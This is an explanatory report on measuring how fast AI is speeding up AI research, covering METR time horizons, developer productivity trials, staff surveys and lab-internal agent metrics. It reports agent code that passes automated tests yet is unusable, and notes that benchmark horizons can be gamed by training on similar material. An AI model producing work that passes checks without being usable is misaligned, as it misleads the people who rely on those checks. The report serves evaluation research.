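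Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. Collecting even an incomplete set of human times for the original suite took several researcher-years, and someone has to spend a week on a week-long task before METR has a human time for it. Long tasks are also harder to make self-contained, because real projects of that length usually involve colleagues and earlier decisions. By April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete.

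On November 20, METR published a new suite with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, as does a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

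### RE-Bench and PaperBench

Most of METR's tasks are software work, and only some resemble AI research. The closest ones come from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems that METR published in November 2024. In one, the agent has to make a training script run faster without changing what it produces. In another, it has to predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 means matching a strong solution that METR prepared.

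METR compared agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents tried ideas more than ten times as fast as people but gained less from extra time.

OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. The agent has to understand each paper, write the code and run the experiments. OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to break the reproductions into 8,316 small requirements, and a language model judges which ones the agent has met. An agent can therefore get partial credit for a reproduction, whereas METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure when calculating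 time horizons.

The best agent in the first tests, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Here too, the model was ahead at first, but the people overtook it after about a day.

These results are now out of date. RE-Bench's eight-hour tasks are part of METR's suite, and leading models' horizons have since risen well beyond eight hours. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same slope as in the example above would have a predicted success rate of 72% on an eight-hour task. Progress on PaperBench is harder to track, because OpenAI has reported newer models' scores on a subset of ten papers, and those scores are not directly comparable with the original 21%.

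METR has developed a measure called the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes as the budget above which a human gets more progress for the money than an agent. The budget includes computing, human labour and the cost of the model. METR first applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. A measure like this has no pass mark, so it should saturate less easily than a set of tasks that agents either pass or fail.

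### How well the trend has forecast

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, leading models would have reached about 5.5 hours by the autumn of 2026, or about 22 hours if it had doubled every four months, the faster pace that METR thought possible for 2024. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, which is longer than even the faster trend predicts, although the change of tasks may explain part of the gap.

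Other forecasters also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she considered this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). In an informal poll, ten METR employees gave an average chance of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models do without writing out their reasoning, projected that their horizon under this condition would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, on a task suite that is also close to saturation.

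The trend was still useful because it gave people a definite prediction to check. In 2025 it implied that agents would soon complete tasks of several hours. Growth has also been fairly regular. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time of 3.6 months as of November is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

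Forecasts further ahead are much less certain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, stands by the 2025 paper's estimate of the long-run trend, which implied that models would reach tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in autumn 2026, models would reach that length before the end of 2027 even at the original pace of one doubling every seven months. But small differences in the shape of the curve can change forecasts greatly. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

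### Disputes about the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to complete the tasks. METR's times are probably too long because the people it hires have never seen the task before, while a professional usually knows the code and the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours.

The people METR tested may also not have tried hard enough. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the time horizon differently, as the task length at which a model's success rate falls to that of humans. The figure in the title, which the essay warns against taking literally, comes from using METR's human results without adjustment. If better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is only 35.9 minutes. METR's definition is more stable because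 it uses a fixed success rate, but it also needs accurate human times.

These errors affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the human times on those tasks would be too short relative to the others, and the trend itself could be wrong.

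Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds fairly well. Fithian proposes publishing the horizon with plots that show where human time stops tracking difficulty.

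Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A company therefore can't infer its agents' horizon in other work, such as designing experiments, from a 12-hour horizon in software.

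*How to game the METR plot* points out that for most of 2025 the leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could raise its models' horizons by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Version 1.1 has more tasks, and METR keeps some of them private, which keeps developers from training on those tasks directly. But models trained on a lot of cybersecurity problems will still tend to do well on cybersecurity tasks.

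### Whether passing the tests means usable work

Automatic scoring allows thousands of attempts, but it checks only what the tests cover. In August 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed a sample of the passing solutions by hand and found none that the projects could have used without further work. The code often worked as intended but lacked proper tests of its own, clear documentation or the project's usual formatting.

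A second study examined SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. In March 2026, METR reported that maintainers of such projects would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. An agent that scores 60% could therefore be producing usable fixes for closer to 30% of the problems.

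The fixes might do better in practice, because maintainers normally explain what is wrong and let the programmer try again, and an agent could also revise its work. METR says only that a naive reading of the scores may overestimate how useful agents are without more human feedback or better prompting. Human review is also fallible, since two maintainers may disagree about the same fix.

The problem may be greater in research, where nobody can write a test for a good idea. The November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet the same models could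 complete software tasks that take people days.

Training may partly explain this gap. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. It has especially improved coding and mathematics, the kinds of task that benchmarks can score most easily. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* shows the same pattern. In the Epoch AI test, models at the top of the capability index still fell short of an employee's standard.

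Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the workforce. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from the chart are dozens of times longer than those OpenAI and Google observe on their own work. His comparison uses horizons inferred from a capability index, not METR's measurements, so the inference may explain some of the gap. METR has never claimed that its tasks represent ordinary jobs, and it found in 2025 that agents did worse on messier tasks. The dispute is therefore mostly about what other people infer from the chart.

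### Why a high correlation proves little

Newer AI models score higher on nearly everything, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate. A benchmark's close agreement with other measures of AI capability, which its supporters often cite, is therefore weaker support than it seems. For example, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) found an R² of 0.977 between 14 models' time horizons and their combined scores on other benchmarks.

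The table gives an invented example of how strong the effect can be. It lists the benchmark scores of eight successive models and the price of a cinema ticket when each model came out.

| Release | Benchmark score | Cinema ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | $11.25 |
| 2 | 18 | $11.75 |
| 3 | 28 | $12.75 |
| 4 | 42 | $14.25 |
| 5 | 52 | $14.75 |
| 6 | 58 | $16.25 |
| 7 | 68 | $17.25 |
| 8 | 82 | $17.75 |

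The R² between the two columns is 0.98, about the same as Donahue's. But if we remove the steady upward trend from each column, the correlation between the residuals is exactly zero. The changes from one release to the next are also unrelated. The score rose by 14 points both when ticket prices rose by $1.50 and when they rose by $0.50.

Time horizons and benchmark scores certainly have more in common than a rise over time, but an R² of 0.977 doesn't measure how much more. A better test would compare models released at about the same time, or check whether unusually large jumps in one measure coincide with unusually large jumps in the other. With 14 models and such wide confidence intervals, the result would be uncertain.

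Predicting a result in advance is also more convincing than fitting old ones. Before METR had measured Mythos Preview, Donahue used the model's benchmark scores to predict a horizon of 16 hours, and METR later estimated at least 16. But extrapolating from release dates would have given nearly the same prediction. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours and Mythos Preview appeared two months later, so a doubling time of 4.3 months implies a horizon of 16.6 hours. Because METR could give only a lower bound, its result doesn't show which method was more accurate, or whether either was right.

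Using the time horizon as a surrogate for faster AI progress requires much stronger evidence. Each point in the drug-trial regression was a treatment, whereas each point here is a model, usually with no measurement of the true outcome. To estimate a trial-level R², researchers would need to know how much each of a series of changes, such as new models or training methods, lengthened the horizon and how much it sped up AI progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic provides one rough estimate of the speedup, at one company.

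Prentice's fourth condition is also doubtful. It requires two models with the same horizon to speed up research equally, however their developers built them. Suppose one developer improves a model's general reasoning while another trains its model on thousands of coding problems with automatic tests. Both models might reach 40 hours on METR's tasks, but the second could be much worse at deciding which experiment to run.

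A randomised comparison between models can at least remove the shared trend, because everyone works at the same time. In the pilot reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people were randomly assigned to work with Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and those with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times faster on one task. This result doesn't measure how much AI progress speeds up, but a series of such comparisons could show whether models with longer horizons help researchers more.

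## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up researchers

Timing people as they do their own work with and without AI tests its effect more directly than a benchmark does. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they believed it had sped them up. This gap between perceived and measured speed-up matters because AI companies still judge the effect on their own research partly by asking staff.

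### METR's trial with 16 developers

Earlier experiments had found large gains, but some used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, and others counted lines of code, which AI can increase without more work getting done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, timed real work. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The average project had more than 1.1 million lines of code.

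1. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR asked them to split up anything longer than two hours.
2. METR then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Where AI was allowed, developers could pick any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
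3. Developers recorded their screens as they worked, sent the code through the project's usual review, and reported how long the task had taken, including any changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. METR measured the proportional change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

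In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were slightly harder. After METR used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for this, the increase was 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The table compares this result with what people expected and converts each figure into a task speed-up, where 1 means no difference.

| Estimate | Change in time per task | Task speed-up |
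|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief after the study | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers got the direction of AI's effect wrong, but they were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

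### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks.

| Evidence that it contributed | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Some (5) | Over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the project; the project's size and complexity; unreliable AI output; AI's ignorance of unwritten knowledge about the project |
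| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; untypical tasks; AI widening a task's scope; the order of the tasks; which developers took part; trading speed for ease; poorer first versions; unskilled use of AI; waiting for output; failing to get the best out of the models |
| Against (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or not using AI; abandoned tasks; the choice of outcome measure; the statistical method; outdated models |

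Developers could choose whether to use AI, so any who noticed that it was wasting their time could have stopped. The slowdown is therefore hard to explain unless they were too optimistic about the tool. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the code and writing it by hand.

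Familiarity also seems to have mattered, since AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they knew best and was more useful when they had to work with something new. But these comparisons are only suggestive because there were so few developers.

In the recordings, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and more time prompting, waiting and checking output. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, or valued the ease enough to accept working more slowly.

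### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

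Neither result rules out zero effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured, because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Leaving even one task out of a study can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten by about 50%, from 38 hours to 19.1. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the study, the measured saving is 5%.

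METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. One didn't finish any of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent AI does speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

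*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to gauge the bias. It deliberately chose values that favour a high speed-up for the tasks and developers most affected, and estimated an overall speed-up of about 20%. That estimate is well short of a doubling, but it depends on the analyst's guesses about work that nobody timed.

METR listed several changes to the design, and each has a cost:

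- Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, should make people more willing to follow the rules, but they cover less ordinary work.
- Giving everyone the same fixed task stops people from holding tasks back, but a fixed task may not resemble the work they would have chosen.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing also stops them from holding tasks back. But it gives people who dislike working without AI more reason to stay away, and it makes an effect harder to detect.

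METR also plans to use questionnaires and data on how developers use AI in ordinary work. Its later pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 used a fixed task and didn't require anyone to give up AI, so it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. On 5 December 2026, METR's front page still featured the 2025 trial and no newer comparison of developers with and without AI.

### What Anthropic's staff reported

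According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of research ability, which gave Anthropic a practical reason to turn to surveys. Anthropic also argued that measuring AI's effect on real work inside the company could be more efficient and ultimately more accurate than building a fixed set of tasks. It described the survey as an initial, qualitative step.

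Anthropic asked 16 technical staff to estimate how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling) and a mean of 152%. Anthropic deliberately included people who weren't heavy users, and noted that these estimates were lower than in earlier surveys of its most enthusiastic users.

In the same survey, 16 people answered whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said it was unlikely, concluded that they had either misunderstood the question or changed their minds, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could replace such a researcher in that time.

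Two months later, Anthropic asked 18 people the same question about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on its tools. The company didn't follow up this time. Staff also gave much higher estimates of how much AI increased their own productivity. Kwa (2026) cites a median of four times for March 2026.

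A figure like "four times" could mean that staff with AI achieve as much as they would if they worked four times as fast without it, that they achieve as much as a company with four times as many people, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Redwood Research points out that these are very different claims, and that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it asked the question. Redwood's rough guess for Mythos Preview, in the first sense, was about 1.55 times. Kwa thinks about 2.5 times is reasonable for coding agents alone, based on the growth in code output.

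### METR's objections

METR's May 2026 critique, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, mostly concerns the question about replacing a researcher, because Anthropic had relied on that question to argue that the risk was low.

The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% and someone who put it at 1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result would be weak evidence that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

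The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR called both the wording and the follow-up conversations minor problems, and saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-ups could correct only answers that overstated it.

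One of the five never gave a direct answer afterwards. In its original version of the review, METR objects that Anthropic counted this missing answer as a no. The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, as many as 17% of all staff could have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

METR's more serious doubt also applies to the productivity estimates. Its 2025 trial had shown that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work, and METR was especially sceptical that staff who had hardly used a model could say what it might do with better tools. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It based this on its own tests rather than the survey, and on the lack of any credible report, months after release, that the model had automated a field of research.

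### Speed and value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful the person's work has become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how the value question was worded.

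The two differ partly because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick. Suppose an academic works 40 hours in a week and spends 4 of them using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 3.9x. But the academic would never have spent 120 hours on that website, and it may hardly matter to the research. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff were thinking about speed in this sense.

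Even the answers on value may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of its value questions. It could see the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. But they may also have overreacted to it, or they may do different work. The sample is also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

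Respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. That is close to what the developers in the first trial had forecast, but METR measured a slowdown in that trial over the same period. The two groups did different work, so the respondents could have been right. Still, their estimate was no more modest than the developers' forecast, even with a year's hindsight.

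METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and easy to run inside a company. It recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, not only the staff who use the tools. It also suggests asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI for a month, and then taking it away from some of them.

### From a felt speed-up to faster AI progress

A company that uses survey answers to estimate how much AI speeds up AI progress has to assume that people who feel faster finish tasks faster, that finishing tasks faster shortens projects, and that shorter projects speed up AI progress.

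| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Felt speed-up to task time | Tested in METR's 2025 trial: developers felt 1.25 times as fast and were 0.84 times as fast |
| Task time to finished project | No experiment; in METR's survey, people reported more speed than value |
| Finished projects to AI progress | No experiment; economic models, and METR's November assessment of one company |

METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that measured both felt and actual speed for the same people on the same tasks. Other surveys could be corrected for the gap between the two in more than one way, with different results. The developers' felt speed-up was about 1.5 times the measured one, and dividing Anthropic's reported speed-up of 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7. Another way is to subtract the developers' overestimate of the time saved, which was 39 percentage points. A speed-up of 4 saves 75% of the time,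 and subtracting 39 points leaves 36%, or a speed-up of about 1.6. Finding out which correction is right, if either is, would take several trials with different models, each recording both what people felt and how long they took.

The inference from faster tasks to faster projects is even weaker. The 2025 trial included code review but left out design discussions and the choice of what to build. If coding takes up half of a project, halving coding time shortens the project by only a quarter. Researchers may also spend some of the saved time on things like the academic's website.

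The speedup shrinks again between projects and AI progress, because progress also depends on compute. Redwood Research guesses that if staff really worked four times as fast, AI progress would be about 1.75 times faster, but nobody has tested that guess by experiment.

### Why one result doesn't carry over to the next model

Each new generation of models changes what is being tested. In early 2025, developers mostly used an editor that suggested changes for them to check. By the end of the year, many were handing whole tasks to agents. AI's estimated effect on the returning developers changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but better models are only one possible reason. The developers were also paid less, had more practice with AI, and were choosing their tasks differently.

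How much AI speeds up coding depends as much on the kind of developer as on the model. Becker and colleagues consider their result compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Writing a short script for a new experiment is closer to that kind of work than to maintaining a million lines of ten-year-old code. But the trial didn't test the parts of research that involve waiting for a training run or deciding what its results mean. We therefore can't infer from the 19% that AI slows researchers down, or from the later figures that it speeds them up by a fifth.

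People's ability to judge their own speed-up may also change. Experience with AI could improve it, but someone who hasn't written code by hand for a year has less to compare with. Trials also take time. METR's second trial began in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so the results covered tools that many developers were about to replace.

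## Counts of agent work and code inside AI companies

AI companies can count things that no outside trial or survey can, such as the hours their agents run, the experiments their staff start and the lines of code that enter their software. These records build up automatically, and collecting them doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published such counts as evidence that AI is speeding up their research.

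Some counts measure inputs, such as money spent on agents. Others measure activity, such as the number of experiments. A few measure successful results, meaning tasks an agent completed well enough to pass some check. Any of these counts can rise while AI progress stays the same, though counts of inputs can most easily.

### Agent hours and spending

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running and converted it into eight-hour days. That is 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, there were fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

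An agent-workday is a unit of time, so it doesn't show how much the agent got done. An agent may finish in one hour what would take a person five, or spend all night on an approach a person would have dropped after ten minutes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the runtime produces 3.1 times the science. A better agent might lower the number of agent-workdays by finishing sooner.

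OpenAI also reported that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures use the prices that outside customers pay, and The Rundown AI notes that they don't show OpenAI's cost of running the models. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison picked out the chart of daily spending as the best illustration of how agents took off at OpenAI (Willison (2026)), and it is good evidence of adoption.

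OpenAI's follow-up of 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put median spending at $2,400 a day, about four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. OpenAI had warned in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its metrics, and the fourfold rise in spending shows why that warning was needed.

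### Experiments, code and requests for help

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025, even though OpenAI had paused or restricted some of its most advanced training that summer. Experiments increased as researchers adopted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute also grew a lot in that time. Researchers with more compute would probably run more experiments even without agents, so the count doesn't measure how much of the increase is due to AI.

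To find out what kind of work agents were doing, OpenAI sorted their output with a list of research tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The title refers to a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer researchers is too vague to track automation, so Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories:

| Category | Work it covers |
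|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models and outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback and decisions |

Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). A 3 means AI does large parts of the work under close direction. Epoch AI calls the ratings subjective and hopes others will improve on them. A more basic problem is that the list describes how people do research. AI systems might not need to write each other memos, for example, and they might make progress in ways the list doesn't cover.

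OpenAI counted the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, in each category. All categories grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total, but tokens are a poor measure of planning because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines.

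One of OpenAI's less formal measures, how often researchers ask colleagues for help, is more persuasive. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have moved. Several teams also saw attendance fall at sessions where they helped researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers often no longer need a colleague when they have a problem, which is a real change in how research gets done, although it concerns troubleshooting rather than discovery.

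Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its shared software, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as many lines a day as they had between 2021 and 2024, when the figure was flat. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write.

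The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret than the number of lines. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 useful lines a day by hand, as she did before, and an agent adds 900 lines of charts and small tools that nobody needs. AI now writes 90% of her code, but her useful output is unchanged.

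### Success on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI also tried to measure how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It used an AI agent to classify work sessions by outcome and by how long a person would have needed for the task. It left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Between January and July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths.

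Leaving out unclear outcomes can change the result a lot. Suppose 50 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 20 are unclear. The reported success rate is 50/80, or 63%, but the true rate could be from 50% to 70%.

A task can count as a success in this data even if a human intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, and 55% of those successes involved an intervention, the unaided success rate would be only 27%. The count doesn't distinguish between short clarifications and rescues from serious mistakes.

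According to the November report, agents working unaided in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presented this as raising the prospect of faster AI development. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

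Because success rates differ so much between kinds of work, the average depends heavily on what researchers delegate. If they gave agents only these two jobs, and 40% of the tasks were monitoring, the overall success rate would be 47%. At 70% monitoring, it would be 63%, even if agents got no better at either job. Monitoring grew between January and August, so a change in the mix may explain part of the improvement. But researchers also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which pushes the average down. OpenAI could separate these effects by reporting what the success rate would have been with the same mix of tasks throughout.

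At Anthropic, a Claude model counts a Claude coding session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The rate would also rise if engineers stopped correcting the agent because they had stopped reading its code.

Anthropic also tested judgement, which it considers Claude's main remaining weakness. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestions better 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

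### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It announced in its report of 6 September that it had reached the goal. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean an AI system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed, how much help it may have or how many kinds of research it must cover. On the most lenient reading, a few successful three-day tasks would be enough. If the intern has to finish most of its tasks unaided, a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is too low, and those tasks are much shorter than a few days.

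OpenAI's agents may still meet a reasonable version of the definition. METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has a 50% time horizon of about a working week, so it should often complete tidy, self-contained tasks that take people days. The October figures suggest that on researchers' real tasks, the unaided success rate falls to 50% somewhere under four hours, a horizon about ten times shorter. Some of this gap may arise because METR's human times come from people new to the task, but real research is also messier than METR's tasks.

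The larger problem is that OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the measurements, used its own AI to grade the agents and then announced that it had met its deadline. Missing a public goal would have been embarrassing. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published at the same time a warning about the dangers of acceleration and called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI therefore had more than one reason to present the acceleration as real.

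Outsiders can do some of this work. When METR assessed Anthropic, the company could redact evidence, but METR reached its own conclusions and was free to publish the main ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations enough access to monitor these figures. OpenAI's milestone would have been much more informative if the company had named a set of tasks, a success rate and an outside judge when it announced the goal.

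### How the counts could rise without faster progress

Apart from the problems with measurement, ordinary changes in how people work could raise every one of these counts.

| Kind | Measure | What could raise it while progress stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Agent runtime | Slower agents, or several agents repeating the same work |
| Input | Spending at list prices | A switch to a more expensive model |
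| Input | Number of agents running at once | One agent splitting its task among several subagents |
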